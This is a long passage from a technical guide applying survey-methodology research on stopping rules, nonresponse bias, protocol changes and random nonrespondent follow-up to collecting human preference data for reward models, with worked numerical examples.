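Lewis adapted this test for surveys that use weights instead of filling in missing answers, and tried both versions on seven job satisfaction questions in each of three agencies, using data from the US government's yearly web survey of its employees. The original test would have stopped data collection after the second wave, the earliest it can, for 19 of the 21 estimates. In one large agency, the estimates at that point were on average 2.2 points below their final values. The weighted version ran for up to five waves there and ended 0.8 points below.

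The weighted version stopped after two or three waves in the smallest agency, which had 1,057 people in the sample, compared with more than 16,000 in each of the others. The estimates there seemed to be rising as much as in the others, and Lewis suspects the sample was too small for the test to detect the rise. A developer who applied such a test to small batches would probably stop too soon for the same reason.

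Estimates also settle for a simple arithmetical reason, which Lewis (2017), in *Temporal Perspectives of Nonresponse During a Survey Design Phase*, works out. If $r_k$ people respond in wave $k$, the cumulative average changes by

$$\frac{r_k}{r_1 + \dots + r_k} \times (\text{average in wave } k - \text{previous cumulative average})$$

One agency in the 2014 employee survey received 1,390 answers in the first wave and only 195 in the seventh, 5.4% of the total by then. Even if those 195 people had differed from earlier respondents by 10 points, the estimate would have moved by only about half a point. So a small change in the estimate may only mean that the latest wave was small. *A new stopping rule for surveys* (Wagner and Raghunathan, 2010) instead recommends stopping when further data probably won't change the estimate.

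More recent rules include cost. Zhang, Wagner and colleagues, in *A Multivariate Stopping Rule for Survey Data Collection*, weigh the cost of collection against the quality of several estimates at once. Wagner, West and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Stopping Rule to Optimize Cost-Quality Tradeoffs*, multiply the predicted cost by the predicted mean squared error and try to make the product as small as possible. A simplified version shows what this implies. Let $F$ be the fixed cost, $c$ the cost of one independent answer, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of an answer and $b$ a bias that more data won't remove. The product $(F + cn)(b^2 + \sigma^2/n)$ is smallest at

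$$n = \frac{\sigma}{b}\sqrt{\frac{F}{c}}$$

With fixed costs of $50,000 and the earlier budget's price of about $11.40 per independent answer, the best stopping point is about 3,300 answers if the pool's bias is 1 point and about 520 if it is 6.4 points. A developer should therefore stop buying sooner from a more biased pool. A reward model needs far more data than a single estimate does, so these numbers are a guide to the direction of the effect, not to how many answers to buy.

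### A stopping rule for a preference round

Suppose the 735 annotators from the earlier budget arrive in seven weekly batches of 105. Each makes 28 comparisons, including four anchor items that everyone sees. One anchor is the comparison about lending money to a brother, chosen because keen and reluctant people disagree about it. The developer also picks one annotator in ten at random and never trains on their answers.

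From the third batch on, the developer asks how far the lending estimate would move if everyone still to come answered like the people in the latest two batches. With $n$ annotators so far and $L$ left to recruit, the answer is

$$\text{movement} = \frac{L}{n+L}\,(p_{\text{latest two}} - p_{\text{so far}})$$

The developer stops buying under the current protocol when three conditions hold together:

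1. The projected movement, including its 95% margin of error, is under 3 points in either direction.
2. No group's share of the comparisons has moved by 2 points or more with the latest batch.
3. Adding the latest batch to the training data has improved the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by less than 1 point, two batches running.

In an invented example, the numbers preferring the cautious reply in the first four batches of 105 are 46, 54, 53 and 51.

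| After batch | Prefer the cautious reply | Projected movement (points) | Comparisons from people wary of AI | Gain in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | – | 13% | – |
| 2 | 47.6% | – | 25% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 48.6% | −0.9 to +3.6 | 29% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 48.6% | −1.6 to +2.5 | 29% | 0.4 |

After the third batch, the estimate is 51.0% from the latest two batches and 48.6% cumulatively. If the remaining 420 of the 735 people answer like those in the latest two batches, the cumulative estimate will change by 420/735 × 2.4, or 1.4 points, with a margin of 2.2 either way. The change could exceed 3 points, so collection continues. After the fourth batch, the projected change is 0.4 points with a margin of 2.0, the group shares are stable, and the reward model has improved little twice in a row. The developer can cancel the last three batches and save $42,840.

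The limits of 3, 2 and 1 points are choices to make before the round. Near an even split, 3 points in a preference share corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. The accuracy condition needs two batches because the measurement is crude. The 42 people held out by then supply about 1,000 comparisons, excluding anchors, so a gain of 0.4 points amounts to four comparisons.

### Stable and still wrong

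The lending estimate has settled at 48.6%, but the population figure is 55%. Three more batches with the same mix of people would leave the estimate at 48.6% and shrink its margin of error to 3.6 points. The resulting range, 45 to 52%, would exclude the population figure.

As Lewis explains in the 2017 paper, a test for phase capacity checks only whether nonresponse bias has changed. Bias is the estimate minus the true value, so subtracting one wave's bias from the next cancels out the true value. A bias of −6.4 points after both the third and fourth batches gives a change of zero, just as two unbiased estimates would. In the agency whose last wave brought in 195 people, another 1,592 never answered. If they differed from the respondents by 10 points, the settled estimate was off by 3.1 points, and no plot of the waves could have shown that error.

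Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem either, because the held-out annotators came from the same pool. The only sign of it in the table is the column showing that people wary of AI supply 29% of the comparisons but make up 50% of the population.

The $42,840 should be spent on reaching different people. To balance the original total of 735, about 79% of the remaining 315 annotators would have to be wary of AI, compared with 29% so far. Paying slightly more on the same platform is unlikely to achieve that.

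A new protocol can also reveal an error that went unnoticed under the old one. Tourangeau describes a telephone survey about crime in which including people who needed six or more calls did not significantly change the estimates. The researchers then cut the interview from 30 minutes to 14 and paid respondents more. The men who responded to the new offer reported fewer crimes against them than earlier male respondents on four of six measures. The evidence was weaker for women. Men who had first refused and then agreed under the old protocol also reported fewer crimes, so the old protocol had not just brought in more of the same people.

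### Stopping a batch, a protocol or the whole sequence

In *Stopping Rules for Surveys*, Wagner (2009) pointed out that Groves and Heeringa say when to change strategy but not when to stop altogether. A developer has to make these two decisions separately, and also decide when to end a single batch early.

A batch should normally run until the developer has received all the data they ordered. A broken interface or a jump in suspected AI use is a good reason to stop early, but an estimate that looks settled is not. In the federal employee survey, people who answered early were less positive about their work than people who answered later. Similarly, a developer who closes a weekly batch on Tuesday loses the slower annotators, who may prefer different responses.

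A protocol has yielded what it can when the three conditions above hold. The developer then changes how it recruits, pays or asks people, or ends the round if no affordable change would reach those who are missing. The change can come at different times for different people. Wagner suggests in *Responsive Design Phases* that phase boundaries could be set case by case, and the medical expenditure survey's limit of six visits works similarly. A developer that ends a round with a known gap should record the size of the gap so that it doesn't carry over unnoticed into later rounds.

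Before ending the rounds altogether, the developer needs evidence from outside the annotator pool that shows whether the target population prefers the newest model to the previous one. Retraining changes the responses that annotators compare, so stable results in the third round are little help in predicting the fourth, except on the anchor items. If 1,000 people drawn from the target population each judge one pair of responses and 52% choose the newer model's, the margin of error is 3 points and the last round may not have improved the model. Another round is then hard to justify if the annotators' answers on the anchor items match the population's. If they still differ, as at 48.6% against 55%, the developer should correct the pool before paying for more training.

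## Changing the collection protocol between rounds

When further effort under one protocol no longer changes the estimates, a developer whose annotators still differ from the population has to recruit or question people in another way. The new protocol should attract people the old one missed. Groves and Heeringa call design features complementary if combining them leaves less error than other combinations would. For example, survey staff could telephone people who live behind locked entrances and visit everyone else.

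In the lending example, 500 keen and 200 reluctant people took part, and 48.6% of them preferred the cautious reply. Suppose the developer makes a different offer to everyone who ignored the first invitation, and 200 more people from the reluctant group accept. Participation in that group rises from 4% to 8%, and 480 of the 900 annotators, or 53.3%, now prefer the cautious reply. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.43 to 0.11. The estimate is still 1.7 points too low, but the majority label is correct again.

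To design such an offer, researchers first have to find out who is missing and why. Before the last phase of the NSFG's sixth cycle, researchers saw in their records that teenagers were responding more often than older people. They thought this was because $40 is worth more to a teenager, so they offered adults $40 in advance and another $40 after the interview, instead of $40 on agreeing to take part. They also paid $5 in advance for the screening interview and more often let one person answer it on another's behalf. The gap in response rates between teenagers and the oldest group fell from 6 percentage points to 3. Because the researchers made all these changes at once and also sent their best interviewers, it is impossible to tell which change narrowed the gap.

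A change can also bring in more responses from groups that are already over-represented, and the overall response rate may not reveal this. Luiten (2013), in *Improving survey fieldwork with paradata*, described an experiment in which the Dutch Labour Force Survey addressed its advance letters to people by name. The overall response rate hardly changed, but households with listed telephone numbers, which were already over-represented, responded slightly more often, while other households responded no more often or even less.

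### What new protocols have cost and achieved

The Chicago survey, which raised its payment from $60 to $100 and then to $150, has unusually detailed cost records. Interviewers cost about $25 an hour and received 37.5 cents a mile for driving. Adding the payment to the respondent gives the cost of each completed interview:

| Phase | Payment | Interviewer hours | Miles driven | Cost per interview |
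|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | 19.2 | 86 | $572 |
| Second | $100 | 15.4 | 87 | $518 |
| Third | $150 | 19.9 | 88 | $681 |

Groves and Heeringa put the saving in the second phase at $45 per interview, less than the $55 these figures imply. Either way, the higher payment saved more in interviewers' time than it cost. The saving is more impressive because late interviews usually cost more than early ones.

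The $100 incentive can't explain the whole drop in hours per interview, however. Before the second phase, interviewers sorted the remaining people by how likely they seemed to agree, and the researchers dropped a random half of the unlikely group. Among the people they kept, 73.7% of the likely group and 38.5% of the unlikely group took part. The researchers also fixed the number of visits. Dropping hard cases would have lowered the hours per interview even with the old incentive. The costs also don't show whether the later respondents differed from the earlier ones.

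The telephone survey about crime, which shortened its interview and paid more, is better evidence on that point. Its original protocol, with up to 20 calls for most people and more for some, had a response rate of 28.5%. The researchers then offered a sample of the nonrespondents the shorter interview, with $5 in advance and $20 on completion, and 9.8% accepted, which raised the overall response rate to 35.5%. Peytchev, Baxter and Carley-Baxter (2009), in *Not All Survey Effort Is Equal*, found that these people differed from the earlier respondents on 5 of 12 measures, whereas extra calls under the original protocol had made no significant difference.

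Tourangeau reports that the final estimates generally changed by less than two percentage points. The newcomers represent about a fifth of the combined sample (7.0 of the 35.5 points), so even a 10-point difference between them and everyone else would move an estimate by only 2 points.

A shorter questionnaire might also have led the same people to answer differently, for instance by giving them fewer reminders of past crimes. This is unlikely to fully explain why the new male respondents reported fewer crimes, since men who first refused but later completed the longer interview also reported fewer.

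In the Netherlands, Luiten and Schouten tried varying the protocol by household in a monthly telephone survey of consumer sentiment. They used records on about 18,000 earlier cases to predict who would cooperate. In an earlier survey on safety, web and paper questionnaires had reached different households. Among households likely to cooperate by telephone, 31.3% had answered on the web and 6.4% on paper. Among those least likely to cooperate, mainly elderly people and first-generation immigrants, 4.8% had answered on the web and 13.5% on paper.

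The researchers therefore sent paper questionnaires to the least cooperative households and web invitations to the most cooperative, and let the rest choose between the two. They then telephoned everyone who hadn't answered, assigning the most successful interviewers to the hardest households and the least successful to the easiest. The regular telephone survey ran at the same time and served as the control.

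The tailored survey had about the same response rate as the regular one (63.8% against 62.8%) and cost 2.6% more. R rose from 0.77 to 0.85, which corresponds to a fall in the coefficient of variation from 0.18 to 0.12. But some of this improvement came from losing cooperative respondents. Tourangeau's figures show that cooperation rose from 62.7% to 65.1% in the least cooperative quarter and fell from 79.2% to 74.7% in the most cooperative. About two-thirds of the narrowing between those two groups came from the fall in the most cooperative quarter. A developer can get the same effect more cheaply by inviting fewer cooperative people.

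### What a preference project can change

Some changes to a protocol mainly affect who takes part, and others mainly affect what their answers measure. Several do both.

| Feature | Effect on who takes part | Effect on what the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment channel | Letters or local groups can reach people who never visit annotation platforms | Small, if everyone does the same task on similar devices |
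| Pay | A higher rate may attract people who found the work not worth their time | Usually small, but it may attract people who let a chatbot do the work |
| Language | People who can't read English can join | Translation changes the prompts, responses and instructions |
| Session length | Short sessions suit people with little free time | Fewer answers come from tired annotators |
| Interface | A layout that works badly on phones drives some people away | Order, position and the number of screens can affect choices |
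| Instructions | Long ones may put people off | Annotators may apply a different standard |
| Answer scale | Probably small | New options change what each choice means |

Even adding a "no preference" button changes the data. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators have no preference between two responses and split evenly when they have to choose. If 60 annotators choose response A, 10 of them are guessing. With the button, the 20 guessers drop out and A gets 50 of the remaining 80 votes, or 62.5%. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward difference of 0.51 instead of 0.41, although nobody's opinion has changed.

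A developer who needs different annotators should try changing the recruitment channel, pay or session length before changing the task. Language is the hardest case, because a developer may need to add languages to cover the target population but then can't separate the new annotators' preferences from the effects of translation. Bilingual annotators can help if the developer randomly assigns each of them to one language.

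### How the design of a task changes the labels

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a late 2022 test of five designs for the hate-speech task described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to the designs and collected three judgments of each of 3,000 tweets under every design.

| Design | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
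| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The researchers assigned people at random and used the same tweets throughout, so these differences come from the design. If a developer used one screen in the first round, then asked about hate speech for all tweets first in the second, hate-speech labels would rise from 26.8% to 33.5%. The developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had become more hateful or the annotators stricter.

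Annotators also tended to find less of whatever they looked for second. When they went through all the tweets twice, they marked 59.0% as offensive if they looked for offensive language on the first pass and 54.4% if they looked for it on the second. Kern and colleagues suspected fatigue. Question order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment they cite, where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language.

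The researchers then trained a small language model on the labels from each design. On labels from all five designs, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, a modest difference. The single-screen design produced the worst model for offensive language, though not for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from the design they had trained on, so there is little sign that each learned the peculiarities of its own design. The choice of design may affect a reward model more, because the size of its scores also matters.

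Kern and colleagues call such effects "researcher-induced concept drift" if each design's labels are equally valid. Changing the design in effect changes the question, so labels from different designs don't mean quite the same thing. If there is a single correct answer, the differences between the labels are errors.

Item order also matters. In their course, Eckman and colleagues warn that annotators may judge an item as more or less like the previous one than it is. For example, a mediocre response may look good after two terrible ones. They recommend showing each annotator the items in a different random order, which spreads the effect evenly across items but doesn't remove it from individual answers.

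Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs that varied the order of the questions, the number of tweets shown together and whether the model had to state its confidence. As the title indicates, the labels were reliable but depended on the design.

### When annotators check an AI's suggestions

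Some projects save time by showing annotators an AI system's suggested answer and asking whether it is right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to this. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

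The experiment varied three features at random. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, half saw only wrong figures in the first three tables, and half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type a correction made people reject fewer of the suggested figures, both wrong and correct. It did not make them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

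Such errors may not cancel out in preference data, because there may be no correct answer. If annotators have to write an explanation only when they reject both responses, fewer will reject both, and the reward model will overestimate how satisfied people are. Every answer should require the same amount of work.

The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it. Early mistakes by the supposed AI didn't make people noticeably more suspicious later. Beck and colleagues had measured some participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate. The participants who hadn't taken the attitude survey are closest to the annotators a project would normally get, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

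The developer in the lending example should therefore be careful with suggestions. The reluctant group is wary of AI and would probably resist suggestions more than the keen group. Recruiting more reluctant people would then change how often annotators accept a suggestion, even if nobody's preference between the two replies had changed. Beck and colleagues studied a task with definite answers, so the size of this effect on preferences is unknown.

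### Separating new people from a new question

If a developer changes recruitment and the task at the same time, the estimate can move for both reasons. Let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the annotators and $p_g$ the fraction of the group that prefers the cautious reply, with $s'_g$ and $p'_g$ for the same quantities under the new protocol. The change in the estimate is then

$$\sum_g (s'_g - s_g)\,p_g \;+\; \sum_g s'_g\,(p'_g - p_g)$$

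The first sum is the effect of a different mix of people, and the second is the effect of people in the same group answering differently.

Suppose the new protocol brings in the 200 reluctant annotators but also adds an instruction to "think about what could go wrong", which makes each group 5 points more likely to prefer the cautious reply. The estimate rises from 48.6% to 58.3%. The better mix of people accounts for 4.8 points of the 9.8-point rise, and the instruction accounts for the other 5.0. The estimate was 6.4 points too low and is now 3.3 points too high. A developer who expected the new recruits to raise it might not suspect that the instruction had also done so.

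The formula can give the wrong result if the people who join under the new protocol differ from earlier members of the same group. For example, wary people who joined only after a second, better offer may be warier than those who accepted the first. The formula would include that difference in the effect of the instruction. Only a randomised comparison can rule this out.

### Testing a change inside the collection

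The National Comorbidity Survey Replication shows the value of such a comparison. Researchers interviewed a second adult in a random quarter of eligible households and could then check the second adults for several possible problems at once. The overall response rate was 72.1% for second adults and 70.9% for primary respondents. Of the diagnoses and background traits the researchers compared, only reported depression differed significantly between first and second adults. Groves and Heeringa recommend experiments of this kind in a survey's first phase, because random assignment makes the groups alike in their characteristics, willingness to respond and tendency to make mistakes.

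Others can also use the experiment to check the researchers' decision not to extend the two-adult design. If the first adult in a two-adult household took the usual 7.2 calls and the second took 4.7, each interview took 5.95 calls on average, or 17% fewer. The average variance of the estimates for mental disorders was about 10% higher than with one adult per household, so the same precision took about 9% fewer calls. For demographic characteristics, variance rose by 33%, and the same precision would have taken about 10% more calls. Each interview also took interviewers' time regardless of the number of calls, so the real savings were smaller still.

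### A procedure for switching protocols

The developer should write the switching rule before the round starts, including the conditions for switching, the new protocol and the result that would justify keeping it. In the earlier budget, each annotator cost $136, and people wary of AI made up 29% of the pool. Each wary annotator therefore cost about $470. Suppose the new protocol splits the 28 comparisons into four short sessions, advertises outside annotation platforms and costs $40 more per person. At $176 each, it is the cheaper way to recruit wary people if they make up more than 38% of those who join. A rule could read:

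We recommend running the current and new protocols for one batch if the lending estimate has settled and wary people supply less than 40% of the comparisons. The new protocol is worth adopting if at least half of its recruits are wary and the test of the task shows no change in the answers.

The developer should next run both protocols at once for an overlap period, before retraining the model, so that annotators under both protocols judge responses from the same version. If the protocol and the model change together, the developer can't tell which change affected the annotators' answers.

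How to randomise depends on the change. If the developer has a list of people to invite, it can randomly assign each person to the old or new offer. It can't assign volunteers to a recruitment channel, but it can run both channels in the same week and give both groups comparisons drawn at random from one pool. For changes to the interface, instructions or answer scale, it should randomly assign annotators to the old or new version after they join, whichever channel they came from.

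A developer who has to change both recruitment and the task can test the changes together, as Beck and colleagues did with their three features. With 210 annotators, 105 from each recruitment channel, half of each group would use the old interface and half the new one. The developer could then use all 210 people to compare the channels and all 210 to compare the interfaces. Who joined wouldn't distort the interface comparison, because both interfaces would have the same mix of recruits.

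An overlap of this size can detect only large changes. With 105 people in each group, a rise in the share of wary recruits from 29% to 50% is well outside the margin of error of about 13 points. For a single anchor item near an even split, the margin of error on the difference between two interfaces is 13.5 points, which is far too wide to detect a 5-point effect. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 people in each group.

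The developer should therefore also compare a statistic that uses every answer, such as how often annotators choose the shorter response. With 28 comparisons per annotator and the earlier assumption of a 0.05 correlation between one person's answers, the margin falls to about 4 points. Opposite changes on different subjects can cancel out in this average, so the anchor items are still worth checking for large shifts.

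*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows that a small set of repeated items may not reveal whether an annotator's standard has changed between rounds. Two annotators labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, in two batches on different days. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches. Of the 80 items that this annotator unknowingly labelled twice, 67 kept their label, two changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. Two changes are too few to show whether the annotator's standard had shifted. Because items came in random order, any shift should have affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the overall rates.

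After the switch, every round should still include the anchor items, with the same prompts and responses. If the interface has changed, the developer can keep showing the anchors in the old format to a small random share of annotators, so that a later change in the answers isn't mistaken for an effect of the new format. Finding the causes of changes over several rounds takes further tests, all of which depend on this link between rounds.

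The overlap can show that the two versions of a task produce different answers, but not which version is better. The developer could repeat some comparisons within each version to see which one gets more consistent answers, though a layout can also influence people consistently. If consistency doesn't settle the question, the better choice is the version closer to how users will read the responses.

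The overlapping batch of 105 people under the old protocol costs $14,280, a third of the $42,840 that the developer saved by stopping early. If only the recruitment channel changes, a smaller group under the old protocol may be enough, because four earlier batches already show whom the old channel reaches. If the task changes, the developer needs the full comparison.

Finally, the developer should log each change with its date, the reason for it, the model version, the results of the overlap and the cost per usable comparison. The log should include the exact instructions and screenshots of the interface, since nobody can later work out what annotators saw from a phrase like "updated the guidelines". Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers had trouble recreating CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. Each comparison should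 also be tagged with the protocol that produced it. Groves and Heeringa listed differences in measurement between phases as an unsolved problem for anyone combining the data, and an analyst can't estimate the size of those differences without the tags.

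## Deciding which people to pursue

A protocol that persuades reluctant people to take part usually costs more, so a developer may not be able to offer it to everyone who ignored the first invitation. Survey researchers either follow up a random sample of nonrespondents and weight each one to represent several others, or use what they know about people to decide who gets more effort. Random sampling has stronger theoretical support, but it needs a list of everyone invited, which most annotator pools lack.

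### Following up a random fraction

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the random method in 1946, for surveys that began by post and sent interviewers to people who hadn't replied. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004), a reprinted excerpt from their article, addresses how many questionnaires to post and interviews to conduct to reach a given precision at the lowest cost.

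Suppose researchers invite $n$ people. A share $r$ responds and a share $q = 1 - r$ doesn't. The researchers pick one nonrespondent in every $k$ at random and pursue only those. If $\bar y_1$ is the average answer of the first respondents and $\bar y_2$ is the average among the people pursued, the estimate for the population is

$$\bar y = r\,\bar y_1 + q\,\bar y_2$$

Each pursued person counts $k$ times in the estimate. If they all answer, the estimate is unbiased, however much they differ from the first respondents. The researchers don't have to know why people didn't respond at first or which recorded traits distinguish them from those who did.

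With $S^2$ as the variance of answers in the whole population and $S_2^2$ as the variance among nonrespondents, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{S^2}{n} + \frac{q\,(k-1)\,S_2^2}{n}$$

The first term is the variance the researchers would get if everyone had answered the first invitation. The second is the extra variance from pursuing only some of the nonrespondents. If $c_0$ is the cost of an invitation, $c_1$ the cost of an easy response and $c_2$ the cost of a hard one, the expected total cost is

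$$C = n\left(c_0 + c_1 r + \frac{c_2\, q}{k}\right)$$

A larger $k$ lowers the cost but raises the variance. If the two variances are equal, the product of cost and variance is smallest at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_2\, r}{c_0 + c_1 r}}$$

Carlson's *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World* shows that this $k$ gives both the most precision for a fixed budget and the lowest cost for a fixed level of precision.

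Take a case in which 40% of people don't respond, an invitation costs $1, an easy response costs $4 and a hard one $40. Then $k$ is the square root of 24/3.4, or 2.66, so the researchers should follow up about 38% of nonrespondents. For every 1,000 invitations, the options compare as follows:

| Share of nonrespondents followed up | Total cost | Equivalent number of independent answers | Cost per independent answer |
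|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | 217 | $23.00 |
| 25% | $7,400 | 455 | $16.28 |
| 38% | $9,480 | 605 | $15.67 |
| 50% | $11,400 | 714 | $15.96 |
| 100% | $19,400 | 1,000 | $19.40 |

Following up anywhere from 25% to 50% of the nonrespondents costs within 4% of the best option, so rough cost estimates are good enough for choosing the share. To get the precision of 1,000 independent answers, researchers could invite about 1,650 people and follow up 38% of the nonrespondents for about $15,700. Inviting 1,000 people and following up all the nonrespondents would cost $19,400.

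Without follow-up, 600 answers would cost $3,400. Following up 38% of nonrespondents adds $6,080 but, after weighting, only the equivalent of five more answers, so nearly all the extra money goes towards removing bias. If the researchers spent the full $9,480 on collecting answers without follow-up, they would get 1,673, and the standard error of a near-even split would be 1.2 points instead of 2.0. The follow-up therefore gives a smaller total error only if the nonresponse bias exceeds about 1.6 points. With 40% nonresponse, that means a difference of about 4 points between respondents and nonrespondents.

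### When people still don't answer

The method removes all nonresponse bias only if everyone who is followed up responds. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, call this a "strong assumption" and consider it unrealistic today.

Carlson found that the formula for $k$ stays the same when some people don't respond, as long as $c_2$ is the cost per completed answer. For example, if researchers spend $40 on every person they pursue and only 40% answer, each answer costs $100, and the best share to follow up falls from 38% to 24%.

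Some bias also remains after the follow-up. Suppose 50% of the first respondents prefer a cautious reply, along with 60% of the nonrespondents who answer the follow-up and 70% of those who never answer. If 40% of nonrespondents answer the follow-up, the population figure is 56.4%. The first respondents alone give 50% and the combined estimate is 54%, so the follow-up removes 4.0 of the 6.4 points of bias. The follow-up could also make the bias worse. If only 40% of those who answered it preferred the cautious reply, the estimate would drop to 46%. Groves and Heeringa warn of this and advise checking the result against an outside figure.

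A developer with a fixed budget should pursue fewer people thoroughly. Neusy and colleagues simulated a survey of 2,375 businesses in which an average of 1,188 ignored the first request. Each follow-up call had a 25% chance of getting a response and a 5% chance of a final refusal. By their formulas, if staff called 439 businesses until each responded or refused, the budget would produce about 366 responses, a response rate of 83% among those pursued. Spreading the calls over all 1,188 would produce about the same number of responses, but a rate of only 31%. When a business's chance of responding to the follow-up depended on its sales, the total error was lowest with a follow-up sample of 400 and grew with larger samples.

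Tam, Holmberg and Wang (2023), in *A note on the optimum allocation of resources*, prefer not to rely on full response. They would let staff follow up every nonrespondent but set the number of visits for each group of similar people to minimise total error within the budget. Their method assumes that nonrespondents in each group resemble the respondents. This is the assumption a developer has most reason to doubt, and random follow-up doesn't need it if nearly everyone answers.

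The first phase also has to close before the researchers draw the follow-up sample. Carlson stresses that they can't use late answers from people left out of that sample, because the sample already represents them. A developer would have to keep those people out of the task, even if they later wanted to work on it. Mather (2024) describes a way to avoid this at Statistics Canada, where everyone keeps getting cheap reminders while interviewers pursue a subset. Early results suggest substantial savings without much loss of quality.

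### What follow-ups have revealed

Researchers posted questionnaires to about 100,000 nurses in California, of whom 27% replied, and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, of whom 39% replied. They then drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, shortened the questionnaire and offered money. Herbert Smith reports in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (2009) that 91% of this sample responded.

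In California, men made up 10.6% of the follow-up sample, compared with 6.0% of the first respondents, and Filipino nurses made up 15.8%, compared with 10.0%. But the follow-up sample and the first respondents hardly differed in how they rated their hospitals, and both averaged 3.11 on a seven-point burnout scale. Adding the follow-up made the estimated total error for the burnout score five times as large, because it replaced a precise estimate from 22,000 nurses with one that gave heavy weight to about 440. In Pennsylvania, where the follow-up sample reported more burnout, the combined estimate was better.

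The same could happen with preference data. Annotators and the people who stayed away might differ in age or origin but agree about most responses, and a developer can find out only by asking some of those who stayed away. The cheapest way to start is to give the anchor items to a small follow-up sample and pay for a larger one only if their answers differ from the annotators'.

*The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Tom Smith, 2006) describes a more typical case. After about ten weeks, this American survey of social attitudes had 2,162 completed interviews and 2,171 people who might still respond. Researchers dropped a random half of those people, pursued the rest for about ten more weeks, and gave each later interview a weight of two. The response rate reached 70.4%. The late respondents did not differ significantly from the earlier ones in sex, race, marital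 status or number of children, but they were more likely to have a degree, a high income and a full-time job, to live in a large city and to support the Democrats. A developer that balanced its annotators only on sex and race would have missed these differences.

### The NSFG's final phase

In the last month of its sixth cycle, the NSFG randomly selected whole areas for follow-up. Its researchers had already predicted each remaining household's chance of giving an interview. They added up these chances within each of 783 small areas to estimate how many interviews the area would yield. They sorted the areas into 16 groups by expected yield and number of unfinished cases, then drew a random sample from each group. The most promising areas were up to about four times as likely to be chosen as the least promising. Interviewers pursued everyone in the chosen areas, which reduced their travel.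 The researchers expected the resulting uneven weights to raise the variance of estimates by about 20%.

The weighted response rate rose from 64% to between 78% and 79% (Tourangeau reports 80%). Carlson's formula shows that the rate would have been the same, on average, if the researchers had pursued a larger or smaller random fraction of the nonrespondents, so a high weighted rate is a poor guide to how many people answered a survey.

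Tourangeau objects that choosing areas full of likely responders may bring in more people like those who had already responded. Weighting partly answers this objection, since an area that was a quarter as likely to be chosen counts four times as much. But weights can't replace the people in the chosen areas who still refused, and refusals were more common where the predicted chances of responding were low.

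The evidence on age goes against the objection. The coefficient of variation of response rates across the survey's 18 age, sex and ethnic groups fell from 7.6% to 4.4%. Women who responded in the last phase also reported more sexual experience than earlier respondents, as expected of an older group. Nobody knows whether the last phase reduced bias on anything unrelated to age, sex or ethnicity.

### Experiments with giving people priority

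Most later surveys took the opposite approach and directed effort towards people who were unlikely to respond. In theory this reduces bias by making participation more even. Tourangeau reviewed the experiments, most of which found small effects:

| Experiment | How researchers set priorities | Effect on effort | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 NSFG experiments, 2006–2010 | Asked interviewers to favour a random subset of cases with chosen characteristics | Significantly more calls in 7 of 16 | Significantly higher in 2 of 16 |
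| Peytchev, Riley and others, 2010 | Paid interviewers $20 instead of $10 for each interview with an unlikely responder | 4.9 calls per person, against 5.0 without the larger bonus | 90.8% against 89.8% |
| Statistics Canada, first trial | Gave priority cases, apparently likely responders, more calls in the middle phase | Possibly fewer interviewer hours | 74.1% against 74.0% |
| Statistics Canada, second trial | As in the first trial | Possibly fewer interviewer hours | 72.8% against 73.0% |

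Two significant results out of 16 is not much more than the one or so expected by chance at the usual 5% level. The researchers who ran the NSFG experiments judged them more favourably, concluding in *Use of Paradata in a Responsive Design Framework* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2012) that their interventions had changed interviewers' behaviour and improved indirect signs of bias, such as differences in response rates between groups. That is compatible with Tourangeau's account, because interviewers can change their behaviour without raising the response rate.

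The 2010 experiment is more worrying. Participation became more even among the people whose interviewers could earn the larger bonus, but the estimated bias went up. That estimate is indirect, because it came from the correlation between people's answers and their predicted chance of responding. The survey was also a panel of people who had taken part before, and about 90% of them responded, so there was little room for improvement. The result is still a reason for developers to watch how anchor items change, as well as whether the pool looks more balanced.

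### Priorities or weights

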